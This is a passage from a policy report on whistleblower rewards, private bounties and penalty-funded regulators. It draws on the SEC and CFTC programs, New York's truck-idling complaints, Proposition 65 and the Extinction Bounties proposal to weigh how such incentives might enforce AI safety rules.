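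Most AI developers' riskiest decisions involve no government purchase, so an AI qui tam law would need another basis for penalties. The simplest is a signed statement. Suppose the law required every developer to file a signed list of the safety tests it had run before releasing a model, and set a $10 million penalty for a false list. If the dozen developers in the thin-testing case had each hidden their cutbacks, there would be 12 false statements and $120 million in penalties. An employee who exposed one of them would receive $2 million at a 20% share. Nobody would have to estimate the harm, just as Dodge's informer could ask for $400 without calculating the customs service's loss.

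The statement would help enforcers penalize a vague decline in testing only if the developers lied about it, since the lie could be proved. A company that openly reported running half as many tests as last year would owe nothing. To penalize that company, the law would also have to set a minimum amount of testing and a penalty for each release that fell short. Legislators would then have to decide in advance how much testing is enough, which the two sides' experts would otherwise argue over in court.

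## Records and studies of the SEC and CFTC whistleblower programs

Congress created the SEC and CFTC whistleblower programs in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and each agency pays awards from a fund that it fills with penalties. Unlike a relator, who can take a fraud case to court without the government's help, a tipster in these programs depends on the agency to bring a case and can apply for an award only if the agency wins.

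Two questions about these programs are easy to confuse: whether rewards bring in information that the agencies can use, and whether paying the rewards out of penalties gives an agency a reason to choose different cases. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

### The $1 million threshold

To earn an award, a person must voluntarily give the SEC or CFTC original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in sanctions. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and the CFTC's *Whistleblower Award Determination* (2026), a proposed rule, both put the total award at 10% to 30% of the sanctions, shared among all the whistleblowers in a case. The CFTC pays more for significant information and sustained help, and less to people who took part in the violation or waited too long to report it.

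The award depends on the money collected, not on the size of the penalty. If a court orders a company to pay $20 million and the company goes bankrupt after paying $500,000, the whistleblower receives between $50,000 and $150,000.

Suppose the imaginary AI regulator copied these rules. An employee who reported the missing safety plan would get nothing, because the fine was exactly $1 million. With a fine of $1.1 million, the employee could have received up to $330,000. The fines for thin testing totaled $5 million, but they were split among twelve developers, at about $417,000 each. If the regulator brought a separate case against each developer, no case would pass the threshold, and someone who had exposed the whole pattern would also get nothing.

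The threshold therefore favors large penalties against a single defendant. A violation that would bring a $900,000 penalty earns the whistleblower no award, however easy it is to prove. The False Claims Act has no such minimum, which is one reason data miners can make a living from suits over small pandemic loans.

Above the threshold, most awards are modest, but a few very large ones account for most of the money. The CFTC granted 73 awards between 2014 and 2025, worth more than $395 million in total.

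| Size of CFTC award | Number of awards | Share of awards | Share of money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to $2 million | 52 | 71% | 4% |
| $2 million to $5 million | 8 | 11% | 6% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 6 | 8% | 12% |
| $10 million to $25 million | 5 | 7% | 21% |
| Over $25 million | 2 | 3% | 56% |

These figures cover the awards the CFTC granted, not the reports it received, so they can't show whether people keep quiet about small violations. They would interest a lawyer choosing clients, though, because whistleblowers' lawyers often work for a share of the award, and two of these awards were worth more than the other 71 combined.

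Both agencies have tried to make smaller cases more attractive to whistleblowers. Since 2020, the SEC has presumed that whistleblowers should get the maximum award of 30% when that comes to $5 million or less. According to the CFTC, the SEC paid the maximum in 46% of such cases before the change and about 89% in the first year after it. Newsroom America reported that the CFTC approved a similar rule in 2026. Had that rule applied since the CFTC's program began, it would have cost the agency less than $4 million in total.

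The CFTC made the change mainly to reduce delays. On average, whistleblowers have waited more than two and a half years between the deadline for claiming an award and the final decision, on top of the time the case itself took. Staff spent about as much effort choosing a percentage for a small award as for a large one, and the agency believed that this was holding up the large ones. Critics of funding enforcement from fines fear the opposite, that large cases will displace small ones.

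### The latest SEC figures

The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 8% more than the year before, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. The fund that pays the awards ended the year with nearly $319 million. Another law firm, Phillips & Cohen, reports that the agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year, compared with over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024. Two whistleblowers split an award of about $98 million in 2024, more than a third of that year's total.

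The SEC denied all 24 whistleblower claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, Whistleblower Network News reported in *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But by the end of September the agency had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. Smoak, who writes for a firm that represents whistleblowers, still thinks the SEC has become stingier but sees strong support for the program within the agency.

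One case can change the annual total so much that the total is a poor guide to whether the program is improving. The number of awards has been steadier, and it is far smaller than the number of tips. In fiscal 2025, the SEC made about one award for every 560 tips it received. The CFTC has made one for every 157 tips since its program began. Both ratios are rough because awards come years after the tips that earned them, and some people send many tips.

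### Do rewards bring in useful information?

Whistleblowers clearly contribute to many cases. The CFTC says they were involved in about 42% of its enforcement actions in fiscal 2024. The cases for which it granted awards through 2025 led to more than $3.3 billion in financial remedies, including about $160 million for victims. Some of these whistleblowers might have come forward without a reward, though, and the agency might have discovered some of the violations by itself.

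In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated the law's effect on fraud. Dodd-Frank applied to every public company at once, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. Instead, they used companies that the law affected less. If a state pension fund owned shares in a company, an employee who exposed accounting fraud there could already seek a reward under some states' false claims acts. Berger and Lee found that accounting fraud became 12% to 22% less likely at companies without this earlier exposure, relative to companies with it.

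That is a substantial effect if the comparison is sound. The comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way after 2010, a turbulent time for corporate regulation. It also relies on indirect measures of fraud, because nobody can count frauds that stay hidden.

Larger rewards may bring in more reports without mainly attracting weak ones. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found evidence of this in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), which studied qui tam suits rather than SEC tips. They compared parts of the country where appeals court rulings had increased the financial incentive to sue with the rest of the country. Where the incentive grew, people filed more suits, the Justice Department investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended with the government joining or the defendant settling. That share should have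 fallen if the money had mainly attracted weak cases.

In laboratory experiments, too, rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, according to a 2023 review by Wallmeier cited in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). The review found conflicting evidence on whether money also weakens, or "crowds out", the moral reasons for reporting.

In an experiment reported in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants decide whether to report lawbreaking that benefited their firm at the public's expense. Rewards made participants considerably more likely to report and did little to weaken their other motives. Letting other people judge the decision discouraged reporting when the public knew little about the harm and encouraged it when the public was well informed. Public judgment would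 probably discourage an employee at an AI company from reporting a slow decline in safety testing, since few outsiders would understand what was wrong.

In the survey experiments reported in *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that offering whistleblowers money may be unnecessary or even counterproductive when a violation already provokes strong moral feelings. But answering a survey is very different from risking a career, so these experiments are better evidence about motives than about how large a reward should be.

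### Thirty whistleblowers, four with a chance of payment

Beri and Baker studied people who had taken that risk. They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, covering 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to record dozens of details about each case, including why the person came forward and what happened afterward.

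At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and eight had some financial motive. Only four used a legal process that could have paid them. Three sued under the False Claims Act, two of them successfully, and the fourth filed a complaint about retaliation. Only Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, might have acted solely for money.

These cases show that some people report serious wrongdoing without a reward. They don't show that rewards are ineffective, because hardly any of the whistleblowers had one available. They also can't show how common it is to report without a reward, because the sample includes only famous whistleblowers whose reports had some effect. It leaves out people who noticed a problem but said nothing because they were afraid of losing their income.

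Safety violations made up 20% of the cases, nearly as many as fraud (23%). This suggests that people with a strong moral motive might go on reporting dangers that pay nothing, while rewards add reports from more cautious colleagues, mostly about violations with large penalties. Lucrative violations would then make up a larger share of reports, even though no kind of violation was reported less often than before. This would count as displacement only if the money displaced the moral motive or the agency had too few staff to read every report.

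Many of the 30 whistleblowers had reasons to stay quiet that a reward would not have removed. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. At least 12 doubted that anyone would act on what they reported. Beri and Baker therefore recommend combining rewards with legal protection, anonymous reporting and an office with enough staff.

They also suggest that an AI program might have to pay whistleblowers more than 30% of the penalty, unless the penalty is very large, because employees of leading AI companies have so much to lose. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has claimed that Meta offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even an engineer who expected to lose $10 million in pay and shares would need a penalty of more than $33 million to break even at a 30% share, and much more if the case might fail. High salaries would therefore make AI rewards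 favor large violations even without a $1 million threshold.

### Too many tips to read

A useful tip has no effect unless someone reviews it. Beri and Baker cite Alexander Platt's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2023) for the complaint that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. At 27,000 tips a year, each person would have to review 540 to 900.

Platt argues that private lawyers have taken over part of this sorting. An overworked agency has good reason to start with tips from lawyers it knows, and Platt found that awards cluster among the clients of a small group of experienced lawyers, some of whom used to work at the SEC. These lawyers could have better access to the agency, or they could choose better cases. Engstrom's study of qui tam suits left the same question open about experienced lawyers.

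The selection of cases begins when lawyers decide which whistleblowers to represent. A lawyer who charged a third of the award would earn at most $200,000 from a $2 million penalty but up to $10 million from a $100 million penalty, and might wait years for the money in either case. Someone with good evidence of a small violation may therefore struggle to find a lawyer, and the agency may receive a weaker version of the tip or none at all.

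AI could greatly increase the number of tips. Sending one is free and doesn't require bringing a lawsuit. Two people sent more than half of the tips the SEC received in fiscal 2024. With a good language model, anyone could send a plausible complaint about every company on the stock exchange. Dodd-Frank also gives people a financial reason to try, because it pays for original analysis as well as inside knowledge. If each tip takes an hour to read, 27,000 tips a year would occupy about 15 full-time employees, and ten times as many would occupy 150.

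Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little damage to compliance unless they succeed. Successful false tips can weaken compliance because a company that expects to be fined whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. But a flood of tips could do harm even if the agency never acted on a false one, because staff might take longer to reach the good ones. People inside companies would then have less reason to report.

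An agency would probably have to use AI to sort the tips too. A system trained to recognize tips like those that earned awards in the past could learn to look for large frauds with clear evidence. At an AI safety regulator, an engineer's account of inadequate testing would look unusual beside machine-written tips about gaps in published safety plans. It would also take longer to verify, so it could easily be ranked near the bottom. Displacement could therefore occur when the agency screens tips, even if its investigators had no interest in money.

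### The CFTC's unstable fund

The CFTC can add penalties to its whistleblower fund only when the balance is at or below $100 million. If a $150 million penalty arrives when the fund holds $99 million, the whole penalty can go in, taking the balance to $249 million, but none of it can if the fund holds $101 million. The balance therefore depends heavily on when penalties arrive and hardly at all on what the agency will soon owe whistleblowers. The SEC has a similar rule with a $300 million threshold.

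This arrangement's weakness became obvious in October 2021, when the CFTC awarded nearly $200 million to one whistleblower, about twice the level at which its fund stops taking deposits. The award also covered penalties that other regulators had collected with the whistleblower's help. The CFTC must count such penalties when it calculates an award, but its fund receives only money the CFTC itself collects.

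A large award could also have forced the CFTC's whistleblower office to close. The fund that pays awards covers the expenses of that office and the customer education office, but awards take priority. In 2021 Congress let the agency move up to $10 million into a separate account that only those two offices could use. This kept them open but did not fix the fund. Two years later, Whistleblower Network News' *CFTC Awards More Than 15 Million to Two Whistleblowers* still described a funding crisis and urged support for a bill that offered a long-term solution.

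The separate account expired on September 30, 2025, and the unspent money went back into the main fund. That December, the CFTC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) warned that if awards now emptied the fund, both offices would "cease operations completely". It added that restarting them could take a long time and that the possibility of a shutdown might already be driving employees away. The inspector general suggested that it might be better for the agency to base deposits into the fund on the awards it expected to pay.

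*CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025* (Schmitt, 2026) reports that awards fell from $42 million in fiscal 2024 to $4.6 million in fiscal 2025. Neither a lack of money nor a lack of tips can explain the drop. The fund held $212.7 million on the day the account expired, and the CFTC received only 47 fewer tips than the year before.

Slow processing is a more likely explanation. The CFTC received more than 300 award applications in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024, twice as many as in 2022, when claims were already taking years. The agency was also losing staff, and in 2025 it moved the whistleblower office from the enforcement division to the general counsel's office. Schmitt quotes Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for whistleblowers, who described the program as "in crisis" and blamed its failure to process cases. Chance may also have played a part, because a large award in one year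 makes years without one look poor by comparison.

In June 2026, the CFTC awarded more than $8 million to five whistleblowers (Bloomberg Government, *CFTC Awards Five Whistleblowers $8 Million for Enforcement Tips*, 2026). It awarded more than $150 million to ten others between July and September, bringing the total to over $158 million (Fuson, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*, 2026). Another 14 whistleblowers were due to share more than $11 million in November (Claims Journal, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*, 2026).

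This recovery may bring the funding problem back. Subtracting $158 million from $212.7 million leaves about $55 million, before any new deposits or other costs. The fund could then accept penalties again, but another award as large as the one in 2021 would exhaust it if no penalties arrived first. The CFTC Office of Inspector General has also begun auditing how well the program handles tips, awards and its own resources (*Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2026).

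An AI bounty pool could easily be less stable than the CFTC's. The CFTC oversees large markets with many traders and still can't predict when its penalties will arrive. An AI regulator overseeing a dozen companies might collect nothing for three years and then win one enormous case. If the pool also paid the staff who read tips, they might lose their jobs when companies were behaving well, or when violations had become harder to detect.

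### Does the fund affect which cases the agencies bring?

A nearly empty fund could, in theory, tempt an agency to look for a large penalty, but much less than penalty retention would, because Congress pays the investigators. At the CFTC, a penalty that goes into the fund can pay for awards, the whistleblower office and customer education, but not for another investigator. The people whose salaries depend on the fund no longer work in the enforcement division. However, the agency's leaders are responsible for both the division and the whistleblower office, and would be embarrassed if the office closed.

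The deposit limits weaken the incentive further. The SEC's fund held $319 million at the end of fiscal 2025, above its $300 million limit, so another penalty would have added nothing. Even when a fund is low, one big penalty may fill it for years. The law also forbids the CFTC to consider the fund's balance when deciding how much to pay a whistleblower, although that rule doesn't cover how it chooses cases.

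Recent SEC enforcement shows no sign that the agency is choosing cases to raise money. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion in monetary relief, continuing a decline. The SEC's enforcement leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases or dollars. This is weak evidence about how the whistleblower fund affects enforcement, since the agency's leaders have their own priorities and the SEC had little need for deposits when the year began. A better test would examine whether the CFTC pursued larger or quicker penalties when its fund was low than when it was full, using the SEC as a comparison.

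The types of tips are also hard to interpret. Schmitt reports that 73% of the CFTC's tips in fiscal 2025 alleged fraud, while 16% concerned technical violations such as poor recordkeeping or failure to register. The technical violations are the nearest equivalent of a missing safety plan, and the threshold may discourage people from reporting them when the penalties are small. But many fraud tips come from customers who have lost money, especially in cryptocurrency schemes, and who would have reason to complain even without rewards.

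## Bounties open to anyone, and the proposal to use them for AI

People who report to the SEC or CFTC often know about only one company's wrongdoing. Other bounties attract people who look for violations full-time, so they show what bounty hunters pursue when they can choose. New York City pays people who film idling trucks, California lets private parties sue over missing chemical warnings, and Chinese law awards money to shoppers who buy substandard food. Some people who worry about advanced AI want to offer huge bounties for exposing dangerous AI development.

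### Filming idling trucks

In New York City, drivers may not leave an engine running for more than three minutes while parked, or for more than one minute beside a school or park. Anyone can film a truck or bus breaking this rule and send the video to the city's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP). If DEP brings a successful case, the person who sent the video receives 25% of the fine. People who bring the case themselves receive 50%, according to WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*. Fines range from $350 to $2,000, so the minimum reward is $87.50 when DEP brings the case and $175 when the person who filmed the vehicle does.

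The rules on proof are exact. NYC DEP's *Citizens Air Complaint Program* says that a video showing exactly three minutes of idling isn't enough, because the law requires more than three. The video must also show the license plate and company name, and capture either the sound of the engine or a visible plume of exhaust. Passenger cars don't count, and someone who films a refrigerated truck has to show that the engine wasn't just keeping the cargo cold.

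Complaints to the city rose from 9,000 in 2019, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Growth and challenges of the Citizens Air Complaint Program* (2024), to 124,330 in 2024, according to NYC DEP's *Local Law Air and Noise Reports for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). A small group files many of them. Jalopnik's *Bounty Hunters Seek Out Idling Trucks In NYC*, citing The New York Times, put the number of regular participants at about 20. In January 2025, one person submitted 1,700 complaints in a day, more than 9% of that month's total. City records list between $585,800 and $895,737 for each of the top five earners since 2019, though CDLLife's *Councilman seeks to reform NYC truck idling law reporting system* quotes one of them as saying that the city hasn't paid the amount it lists.

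These bounty hunters pursue small violations, but often ones committed by large companies. In May 2026, the city announced it had recovered more than $9 million in unpaid idling fines from Amazon (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026)). A company with thousands of delivery vans can owe millions even though no single fine is more than $2,000.

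The complaints have changed how some companies operate. After 420 complaints, the armored car company Loomis agreed to electrify its whole fleet by 2025 (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Adams Calls out Worst Truck Idling Offenders*, 2023). The effect on air quality is less clear. One participant, Efraim Rosenbaum, estimated from personal impression that idling nearby had fallen to about 20% of its former level (citymeetings.nyc, *Testimony by Efraim Rosenbaum on the Citizens Air Complaint Program*, 2024). Official measurements show a 60% fall in fine particles over two decades, but most of it came before the program's rapid growth.

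### Paid and unpaid reports

New Yorkers can also report idling to the city's 311 hotline, which pays nothing. Comparing DEP's 2024 figures for the two kinds of report, shown below, gives a rough idea of how money affects where people look for violations.

| Borough | Paid program | Share | 311 hotline | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Manhattan | 83,110 | 67% | 2,301 | 46% |
| Brooklyn | 30,921 | 25% | 1,256 | 25% |
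| Queens | 8,100 | 7% | 877 | 18% |
| Bronx | 1,953 | 2% | 331 | 7% |
| Staten Island | 246 | 0.2% | 195 | 4% |

The paid reports are more concentrated in Manhattan, and the Bronx has a much smaller share of them than of the unpaid ones. This may be partly because the hotline accepts complaints about cars, while the paid program covers only trucks and buses, which may be more common in Manhattan.

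The gap was also smaller in 2023, when Manhattan had 68% of the paid complaints and 62% of the unpaid ones, according to NYC DEP's *Local Law 58 Annual Report Calendar Year 2023*. The next year, Manhattan's hotline complaints fell from 6,216 to 2,301 while its paid complaints rose by about 27,000, so some people may have switched from the hotline to paid complaints. But the Bronx had a smaller share of the paid complaints in both years.

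Rohit Aggarwala, then DEP's commissioner, argued that this pattern largely left out the places where dirty air did the most damage. He showed the City Council maps on which complaints clustered in central Manhattan, the wealthier parts of Brooklyn and western Queens (citymeetings.nyc's *CACP's failure to improve air quality in environmental justice communities* (2024)). Chris Hartman, a public health professor who takes part in the program, replied that 26% of complaints came from disadvantaged areas (citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Chris Hartman, Public Health Professor and Citizen Participant* (2025)). Both may be right, and someone would need to measure how much idling happens in those areas to settle whether bounty hunters neglect them.

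The bounty itself gives people no reason to film where idling does the most harm. A video of a truck idling in a business district earns the same as one taken in a neighborhood full of children with asthma, though a shorter video is enough if the truck is next to a school or park.

### Inspectors who process videos

Most of the complaints are accurate. The city's hearing office upholds about 90% of idling violations, according to Meyer (2026), in *Watchdog*. Some people have committed fraud, such as by submitting the same video twice with different allegations (citymeetings.nyc's *Unprofessional behavior and fraud in the Citizens Air Complaint Program* (2024)), but Aggarwala told the council that very few complaints were false.

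Accurate complaints still take time to process. In March 2025, Aggarwala testified that this program took up 94% of administrative staff time in DEP's air and noise division and 65% of inspectors' time (citymeetings.nyc's *Air, noise, and hazardous materials enforcement* (2025)). DEP reported having 65 of these inspectors, so the program occupied the equivalent of about 42 of them. Aggarwala said this was a key reason the department couldn't expand its noise cameras or do more about dust and construction noise. The program had also drawn inspectors away from the neighborhoods with the worst health problems. In 2024, DEP received 57,739 noise complaints and issued 1,581 noise summonses, while its inspectors issued 86,571 summonses for idling.

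This is more direct evidence of displacement than the police studies provide, because it concerns how staff spent their time. However, Aggarwala had a reason to emphasize the program's burden, since he was asking the council to pass a bill that would scale it back. DEP also took on some of the work voluntarily. The law lets it wait 45 days and leave the citizen to pursue the case alone, but Aggarwala had directed staff to do the paperwork anyway (citymeetings.nyc's *Challenges with citizen air complaint program and its impact on DEP resources* (2025)).

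The displacement happened because bounties brought in complaints faster than DEP could add capacity. Complaints grew almost tenfold, while capacity grew fivefold. This didn't depend on officials wanting the money, so the same could happen at an AI regulator that sent all its fines to the treasury.

Police enforcement shrank too. Officers wrote nearly 6,000 idling tickets in 2018 but were on pace for only 52 in 2023, according to Streetsblog NYC's *NYPD All But Abandons Idling Enforcement Amid Climate Crisis* (2023). They may have left the job to paid citizens or lost interest for some other reason.

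Companies have responded by delaying hearings, suing and seeking exemptions, all of which AI developers could also afford to do. DEP reported that the 2024 summonses led to $34.2 million in fines, of which companies had paid $9.5 million. Meyer describes a study by the watchdog group Reinvent Albany, which found that 19% of the 13,837 hearings scheduled over a month in summer 2026 were postponements of earlier ones. One sightseeing company had 1,429 postponed violations worth nearly $1 million. Some of the companies with the most postponed hearings have also obtained exemptions from the idling law. The bus industry has sued in federal court to end the program, and New York's trucking association has filed its own suit over the law (Guthrie, 2026, *TANY leads lawsuit against New York City's idling law*).

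### Missing chemical warnings

California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. After giving a business 60 days' notice, almost anyone can sue it on the public's behalf and keep a quarter of any civil penalty. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation, and the business may also have to pay the plaintiff's lawyers, according to Keller and Heckman's *December 2025 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims*.

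The lawyers' fees can be worth much more than the bounty. In one settlement over DEHP, a chemical that softens plastic, the company LA Girl agreed to pay a $13,000 penalty and $52,000 in legal fees and costs (California Attorney General's *60 Day Notice 2025-04418* (2025)). The bounty, a quarter of the penalty, was $3,250, so the payment for fees and costs was 16 times as large. An enforcer who depends on fees can make money from cases with small penalties if the cases are similar enough to bring repeatedly.

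Private enforcers sent more than 2,600 notices in the first part of 2026, mostly to companies that sell food, personal care products and clothing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026). In 2024, one enforcer sent 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica over missing warnings about alcohol, the National Law Review reported, and five of the restaurants had settled by paying $500. The warnings would probably have told diners little they didn't already know about the harms of alcohol.

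Many other cases involve lead, which is dangerous, especially to children. Lead accounted for 297 of roughly 490 settlements and judgments in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures in Bureau Veritas' *CA Proposition 65* (2025). A laboratory can detect it cheaply in a jar of spice, so here the easily proved violation may also be a harmful one. The harm depends on the amount of lead, which a count of settlements doesn't measure.

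In other cases the danger is in doubt. A federal court has barred enforcement of the warnings for acrylamide in food, which forms when people fry or roast starchy foods, because scientists disagree about whether the amounts in food cause cancer. The state has appealed, according to the National Law Review. Enforcers also filed more than 100 lawsuits in 2025 over diethanolamine, an ingredient in some cosmetics. In June 2026, the state's attorney general agreed to a judgment in favor of an industry group that had challenged the chemical's cancer warnings.

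The suits may improve products as well as labels. LA Girl's settlement required a warning on existing stock sold online if it contained more than 0.1% DEHP, which gives the company a reason to use less DEHP. But a company can also comply by adding a warning without changing the product.

A California bill would require judges to find that a settlement provides a public benefit before approving it (California Assembly, *AB 2577*, 2026). The bill would do little about deals like LA Girl's, which the parties didn't submit to a court.

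### Food labels in China

In China, the seller pays the shopper directly, and the shopper keeps the full amount. Under the Food Safety Law, someone who buys food that violates safety standards can claim ten times its price, or 1,000 yuan if that is more. A 20-yuan jar of honey can bring in 1,000 yuan. *Professional claimants* buy products they know are defective so that they can collect these payments.

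Labels are easy targets because a claimant can find a missing ingredient or a wrong date by reading the package, while proving contamination requires a laboratory test. The 2015 revision of the law exempted labeling flaws that neither affect safety nor mislead consumers. In 2024, the Supreme People's Court told judges to limit awards to the quantity someone might reasonably buy for ordinary use, so a claimant can no longer multiply the award by buying many jars of the same mislabeled honey. Both changes reduce the reward for trivial cases without increasing the reward for finding dangerous food that is correctly labeled.

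### A fine for building dangerous AI

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson proposes enforcing nearly all criminal law with bounties. Courts would punish almost every crime with a fine, and whoever gathered the evidence and convinced the court would receive a bounty. Everyone would have to carry insurance worth at least a few million dollars against such fines, so that even a poor offender's fine would be paid. Hanson calls this system *fine-insured bounties*.

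The insurer would do much of the crime prevention. Because it would have to pay a client's fines, it could monitor the client, forbid risky behavior or raise the premium. Hanson suggests setting the fine at the harm the crime does, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement.

The website Extinction Bounties proposes using this system to stop the development of dangerous AI. Companies could no longer trust their employees to keep a secret. Suppose Arkansas imposed a $1,000 fine on anyone who tried to advance AI and paid the money to whoever reported them. A member of a 50-person team who reported everyone, including themselves, would collect $49,000 from the others and get their own $1,000 back. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* would fine companies just for developing a prohibited system, so the reporter wouldn't need to wait for an accident.

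Hanson's formula can produce impossibly large fines when the harm is human extinction. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values each of 8.2 billion lives at $10 million. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would then do expected harm of $82 billion, and one with a 1% chance would do $820 trillion, which no company could pay. The site suggests that a $1 million fine would deter most talented people, who have plenty of other career options. To stop rich backers from just paying the fine, hunters could report the same project repeatedly, until it owed $1 million per person per day.

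This makes the fine easier to collect, but the amount no longer depends on how dangerous the project is. Under Hanson's formula, a hunter would earn 10,000 times as much for exposing the project with a 1% risk as for exposing the one with a one-in-a-million risk. With a flat fine, both would pay the same per employee, so hunters would choose according to how many people worked there and how easily they could prove it. A careless team of five would be worth $5 million a day, and a careful team of 1,000 $1 billion.

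### Bribes, false reports and offenders who can't pay

Proponents have considered the obvious ways such a scheme could fail, including the bribery problem that Becker and Stigler identified. In an example from Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a lab facing a $50 million fine offers a hunter $15 million to stay silent, which is more than the $10 million bounty. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, also on Overcoming Bias, Hanson points out that such deals are risky because another hunter may find the same evidence, the first may keep demanding money, and the person offering silence may be recording the conversation.

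If the fine were more than about three times the bounty, Hanson would still ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. A serious drawback of the ban is that a hunter who learned that someone was about to commit a crime couldn't sell a warning to the insurer, and might wait for the crime to earn the bounty. Hanson accepts this and relies on insurers to notice trouble early. Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* instead proposes paying the reporter close to 100% of the fine, which leaves almost no room for a bribe but encourages the excessive enforcement that Landes and Posner predicted.

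Under Hanson's proposal, bounty hunters get paid only if they win, which should discourage false reports. But New York's experience suggests that handling valid reports is the bigger problem. Its complainants also get paid only when they win, and most of their complaints are sound, yet processing them absorbed most of a city division's time. Hanson's hunters would pay to gather evidence and argue the case, which would relieve the regulator, but judges would still have to hear it. New York's idling cases typically wait at least 15 months for a hearing, and a dispute over a video of a parked truck is much simpler than a dispute over an AI model.

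Compulsory insurance is meant to cover fines that offenders can't pay. Extinction Bounties' *But Who Would Insure a Criminal?* argues that insurers would protect honest clients from rare accidents and make coverage ruinously expensive for reckless ones. If an insurer dropped a client, bounty hunters would know to investigate that client. This seems plausible for moderate fines, but no insurer could cover the $82 billion that a lab of 1,000 people would owe after 82 days at $1 million per person per day.

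Insurers might help with diffuse risks, because they could inspect a client's safety work as a whole instead of looking for one provable breach. An insurer that audited all twelve developers in the thin-testing example could notice that each had cut back. The more it expected to pay in fines, the harder it would press them to stop. At the odds and fines assumed earlier, thin testing would cost the insurer an average of about $42,000 per client, compared with $900,000 for a missing safety plan, so it would worry far more about the missing plan.

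### Clear rules for trucks, fuzzy rules for AI

Extinction Bounties introduces its idea in *The Hook* with a hypothetical $1,000 fine for dropping a candy wrapper, paid to the first person who reports it. In the example, people soon put up cameras, even on secluded beaches, where they have fewer rivals for the money. Hanson similarly expects bounty hunters to enforce the law equally everywhere, including in poor neighborhoods that police neglect.

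New York's bounty hunters, however, file most of their complaints in Manhattan, even though they have fewer rivals in the Bronx. This may be because more trucks idle in Manhattan or because it is more convenient. Hanson would let the government correct such gaps openly by changing the bounty, so the city could pay more for a video from the South Bronx.

In *Expand Bounty Hunting*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also suggests countering the preference for easy cases by raising the bounty slowly as time passes after a crime. Easy cases would then be solved for small bounties, and hard ones would eventually become worth pursuing. The thin-testing case would cost $1 million to investigate, with a 10% chance of success, so a hunter would need a bounty of more than $10 million. The fines come to only $5 million, so the government would have to raise them or pay more than it collected. Someone would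 also first have to suspect a violation.

Litter, idling, missing warnings and faulty labels are all violations that a stranger can see or test for. New York still needed detailed rules on idling, covering refrigerated trucks, school buses and exactly when the three-minute limit is exceeded. *The Goal*, by contrast, says the definition of prohibited AI development should probably be "left a little fuzzy", with existing models allowed and more powerful ones probably punishable. That might frighten more developers, because nobody could be sure of staying within the law. But *The Catches* warns that massive fines and poorly defined violations could also scare researchers away from work on AI safety. Fuzzy rules would also give judges more to decide and make it harder for insurers to set a price.

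A sharper rule would ban training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. *The Goal* notes that large projects need specialized chips and many skilled workers, both of which are hard to hide, so employees and outsiders would have evidence to look for. Bounties might enforce such a limit quite well, but they would do much less about a developer that stayed below it and tested its models carelessly.

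## Regulators that keep part of the penalties they collect

Regulators that keep some of the penalties they collect are the closest comparison to an AI regulator funded by fines because, unlike bounties, which pay people outside the agency, retained penalties pay the agency that chooses the cases. They are also the least studied, partly because records are poor. In 2014, Lemos and Minzner predicted in detail how such regulators would behave, but they knew of no study that had tested these predictions outside the forfeiture of seized property. In *Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government* (2016), DeMuth and Greve complained that neither Congress, the Treasury, the White House budget office nor the enforcement agencies published systematic accounts of the money that federal agencies raise for themselves.

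### What retention should change

An agency deciding whether to bring a case is supposed to weigh the public benefit against the cost. If it keeps part of the penalties, it can also count that money, which always favors bringing the case. Lemos and Minzner therefore expect more enforcement, even if the legislature cuts the agency's funding in response. Suppose an agency spends $10 million a year on enforcement, $7 million from the legislature and $3 million from penalties. If the legislature cuts its funding to $6 million, the agency will probably try to collect $4 million in penalties to keep all its staff. In 1990, the US Attorney General urged federal prosecutors to increase forfeitures because the Justice Department was in danger of missing a $470 million budget target.

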